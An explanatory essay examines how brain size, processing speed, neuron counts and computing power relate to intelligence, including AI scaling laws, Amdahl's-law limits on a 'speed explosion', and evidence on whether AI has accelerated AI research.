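Improving the brain's hardware matters for intelligence only if it would make someone think better. Nobody can test this by doubling a brain's speed or size, so researchers have compared people with each other, people with other animals, and newer computers with older ones.

### Brain volume and test scores

*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in IQ that goes along with brain volume, which is about 6%. If you picked two people at random, the one with the bigger brain would have the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

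The first study to use MRI scans reported a correlation of 0.51. Later studies found much weaker correlations, and some of the published figures are probably still too high because researchers tend to report stronger results. When Pietschnig's team chose and analysed the studies in many other ways, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, avoided mixing studies by using a single British project, in which 18,426 people had a brain scan and took at least one cognitive test. They found a correlation of 0.28 between total brain volume and general intelligence. Several measurements of grey and white matter together explained 5.4% of the differences in intelligence among middle-aged people and 13.6% among older people.

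Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, think the link between brain size and intelligence is "probably causal". The correlation alone doesn't show this, but family and genetic studies support it. Within families, the sibling with the larger brain also tends to have the higher IQ, so the link doesn't come only from differences between families. In one study, the 24 genetic variants most clearly linked to brain volume all affected intelligence in the same direction as brain volume. If the directions were random, the chance of that would be one in 17 million. Of 243 variants linked to intelligence, only 151 affected brain volume in the same direction, as we would expect if brain size is one of many influences on intelligence.

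But the pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris suggest that volume may stand in for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (2025) cites evidence that intelligence is linked to the area of the cortex but not its thickness.

Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. If the general correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ applied to this difference, men would average about 5 IQ points higher (0.24 × 1.4 × 15). The actual difference is close to zero, so other features of the brain must make up for size.

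Brain size can be important even if it explains only a small share of the variation in test scores. People need oxygen to think, but it explains almost none of the differences in healthy people's scores because nearly everyone gets enough. Human brains are fairly similar in size, so we can't infer from these studies what a brain ten times larger would do.

### Reaction time and connections

Reaction time predicts test scores better than brain volume does, at least when the task involves a choice. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) tested 2,196 people in the west of Scotland aged about 30, 50 or 69. In the simple task, people pressed a button when a zero appeared. In the choice task, which was harder, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit on the screen.

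| Measure | People | Correlation with test scores | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume, combined studies | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Brain volume, UK Biobank | 18,426 | 0.28 | 8% |
| Map of connections | 18,642 | up to 0.26 | up to 7% |
| Simple reaction time | 2,196 | −0.27 to −0.32 | 7–10% |
| Four-choice reaction time | 2,196 | −0.44 to −0.53 | 19–28% |

The shares overlap, so they can't be added together. The reaction-time figures may also be too high because the intelligence test had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, which rewards quick people. People also differ little in speed. At 30, someone faster than 84% of their age group on the four-choice task was only about 13% faster than average.

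The effect of speed is clearer in a test without a time limit. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) analysed the results of 1,176 people who had solved up to 24 pattern puzzles of increasing difficulty. People with higher intelligence scores were quicker to answer the first eight correctly, but slower on the other sixteen. In computer simulations, brain networks that settled on an answer quickly also made more mistakes. However, the study counted only the times for correct answers, and weaker solvers who got a hard puzzle right may have made a quick, lucky guess. Many people couldn't solve the hard puzzles even with unlimited time, which is stronger evidence that intelligence depends on more than speed.

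Schirner and colleagues point out that training people to respond faster doesn't improve their performance on other tasks. So speed may be a sign of a well-functioning brain without being the main cause of its intelligence. Some psychologists consider working memory more fundamental. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* describes a way to combine the two views: people have limited time to process and rehearse what they hold in mind, so faster processing may let them hold more.

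The directness of connections between brain areas is another possible cause. Researchers measure it as global efficiency:

*E* = (1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) × Σ 1/*d*(*i*, *j*)

Here *n* is the number of brain regions, *d*(*i*, *j*) is the length of the shortest route between regions *i* and *j*, and the sum covers every ordered pair. A strong connection counts as a short one. Some small studies in 2009 found that people with more direct connections did better on tests.

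*General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) mapped the connections between 85 brain regions in 38,824 people. When the team weighted connections by the number of fibres they could trace, global efficiency and two other measures of the whole network typically correlated at about 0.18 with general ability. The team also used 818 individual connections to predict the scores of people they had set aside for testing, and these predictions correlated with the actual scores at up to 0.26. But the number of traced fibres had a correlation of 0.80 with brain volume. When the team adjusted for the size of each region, the average link between a region's connections and ability fell from 0.10 to 0.03. Much of the apparent benefit of better wiring may therefore come from having a bigger brain.

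### Neurons and ability in other animals

Brain size varies far more between species than between people. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that species with larger brains for their body size tend to be better at learning, controlling their impulses and finding new ways to get food. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal had to reach around a transparent cylinder to get food without first bumping into the front. Absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to body size.

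The number of neurons in the cortex seems to predict ability better still, and the best evidence comes from birds. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that a macaw has more neurons in its equivalent of the cortex than a macaque monkey has in its cortex, although the macaw's brain weighs only about 20 grams and the macaque's weighs over four times as much. This helps explain how parrots and crows can match monkeys at many tasks. However, in a 2016 study by Can Kabadayi and colleagues, ravens did as well as chimpanzees on the cylinder task, although chimpanzees have several times as many cortical neurons. The task may be too easy to show a difference between them.

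The elephants' poor result in MacLean's study is harder to explain. They took only one task, following food as it moved between containers. Their cortex has fewer neurons than ours but about three times as many as a macaque's, so neither brain size nor neuron number predicts that they would do so badly. But the task relied on sight, and elephants depend more on smell and sound. Pilot whales may have twice as many cortical neurons as people, but nobody has a test that compares the two species fairly. An animal without hands could also be more intelligent than its achievements suggest.

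Having more neurons doesn't necessarily improve every ability. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The children's brains were more than twice as large, yet they did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes. The children did much better at learning from others and understanding what others intended. Human achievements may therefore depend heavily on the ability to accumulate knowledge from other people. A bigger brain may have made that ability possible but doesn't guarantee it.

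### Computing power and AI capability

Engineers can change a computer's hardware while keeping its software nearly the same. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to their errors in predicting text:

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*L* is the average error per token, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The error can't fall below 1.69, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP. When engineers divide the computation optimally between parameters and training tokens, ten times as much computation reduces the avoidable part of the error by about 30%. So hardware alone helps, but each further improvement needs a much larger increase in computation.

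Much depends on how well the hardware is used. The language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a later model from the same team, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly the same amount of computation. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla scored 67.6%.

Language models have improved quickly as computing power has grown. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. Its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Developers also improved their algorithms and data over the same period, so better hardware explains only part of the rise.

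Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in computation each year. Actual computation grows fivefold a year, so the combined increase is about 14-fold, and actual computation accounts for about 61% of it on a logarithmic scale. Ho's margin of error, from 5 to 14 months, means the share could be anywhere from about half to three-quarters. The calculation is only a rough guide because it leaves out most of the training that models now receive after learning to predict text.

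The gains from hardware and algorithms may not be fully separable. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the gain from algorithms came from designs that work better the more computation they have, especially the transformer, which today's language models use. These designs would have helped much less on the hardware of 2012. Researchers also need many chips to test new algorithms.

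New methods can speed up gains in capability without a matching change in hardware. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Around that time, developers began training models to reason at length before answering. These models also use more computation for each answer, but the extra computation was much less useful until developers trained models to use it.

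### Amdahl's law and research

A faster mind still has to wait for experiments, deliveries and meetings. Suppose these take up 10% of a year-long project and thinking takes up the rest. If the thinking runs 1,000 times faster, it shrinks from about 330 days to 8 hours, but the other 36 days remain. By Amdahl's law, the whole project runs only about ten times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | Gain if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
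|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 500 times |

The same problem affects what Sotala calls a speed explosion, in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and then design the next ones sooner. Suppose each design takes a year of thinking at the original speed and doubles the speed of thought. The generations take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so speed grows without limit within two years. If a factory also needs six months to build each generation, the generations take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and none can take less than six. Speed then ends up doubling only about twice a year.

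However, a fast mind could organise its work differently from a person, by running more tests at once. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 possibilities, and each test takes a week. Testing the middle dose, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on takes ten tests and ten weeks. Testing 31 evenly spaced doses at once narrows the possibilities to 32, and another 31 tests settle the answer. This takes only two weeks but needs 62 tests. A mind that can plan and analyse many tests at once would gain a lot from this approach if it had enough equipment.

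Simulation can replace some experiments. Engineers already test aircraft designs on computers before building them. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a very fast mind might live in a virtual world to avoid waiting for the physical one. But a simulation is useful only when its designers understand the subject well enough to model it, and the most important experiments are often about things nobody understands yet. Thinking more can also help researchers choose better experiments, so they need fewer.

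Working in parallel brings diminishing returns too. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter argues that the number of important discoveries has hardly changed even as the number of scientists has grown enormously. Another replies that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, and says each of his experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had to be more complicated than the last. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provided firmer evidence when they calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

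### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI companies now use their own models for much of their programming, so their progress is a practical test of these arguments. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. By Anthropic's own ratings, made with the help of its models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But in its 2026 assessments, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

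Epoch AI's index doesn't show a recent acceleration either. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. AI could still be helping research despite this steady rise, because research may be getting harder. Doubling the pace is also a demanding standard. If engineering takes up half of a research project, the project can't go more than twice as fast even if the engineering takes no time.

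Studies of programmers show smaller gains in finished work than in the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan in September 2026. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% gain would imply, by Amdahl's law, that coding had taken up about 36% of the work. Coding activity is an imperfect measure of speed, but the figures suggest that reviewing, testing and deciding what to build still take much of the time.

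Evidence from controlled trials is less clear. In 2025, METR randomly chose whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, which shows that people's impressions of their own speed are unreliable. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Some programmers had refused to do certain tasks without AI, so the estimate may understate the time AI saves.

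Faster engineering also doesn't ensure good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

### Whether speed can replace quality

Yudkowsky and Soares treat better thinking as an advantage on top of the 10,000-fold increase in speed they describe. A fast enough mind could make up for somewhat worse thinking by trying more possibilities. Suppose a problem depends on finding the right combination of 5 facts out of 50. There are about 2.1 million combinations, so checking one a second takes 25 days. A mind 10,000 times faster needs three and a half minutes.

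With 1,000 facts, there are about 8 trillion combinations of five. The ordinary mind needs 260,000 years to check them all, and the fast one still needs 26. A better mind might see at once that only a few are worth checking. Holding more facts in mind could help, because someone who can consider only four together can't see directly how five fit. They can write down intermediate results, but they have to know which ones to record. Speed and paper may be enough if the problem breaks into smaller parts, but otherwise no realistic speed makes up for not knowing which combinations to check.

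Board games let researchers measure how computation in training trades off against computation during play. In 2021, Andy Jones trained programs of different strengths to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much during play. A weaker program could therefore match a stronger one by using more computation during play. Hex suits this approach unusually well because a program can work out the exact consequences of every move without trying anything in the real world.

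A chess program that judges positions well can beat one that examines many more of them. In 2018, DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, but did far more calculation on each one. It used a neural network that had learned by playing millions of games against itself on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero's better judgement therefore depended on both powerful hardware and a training method that could turn computation into skill.
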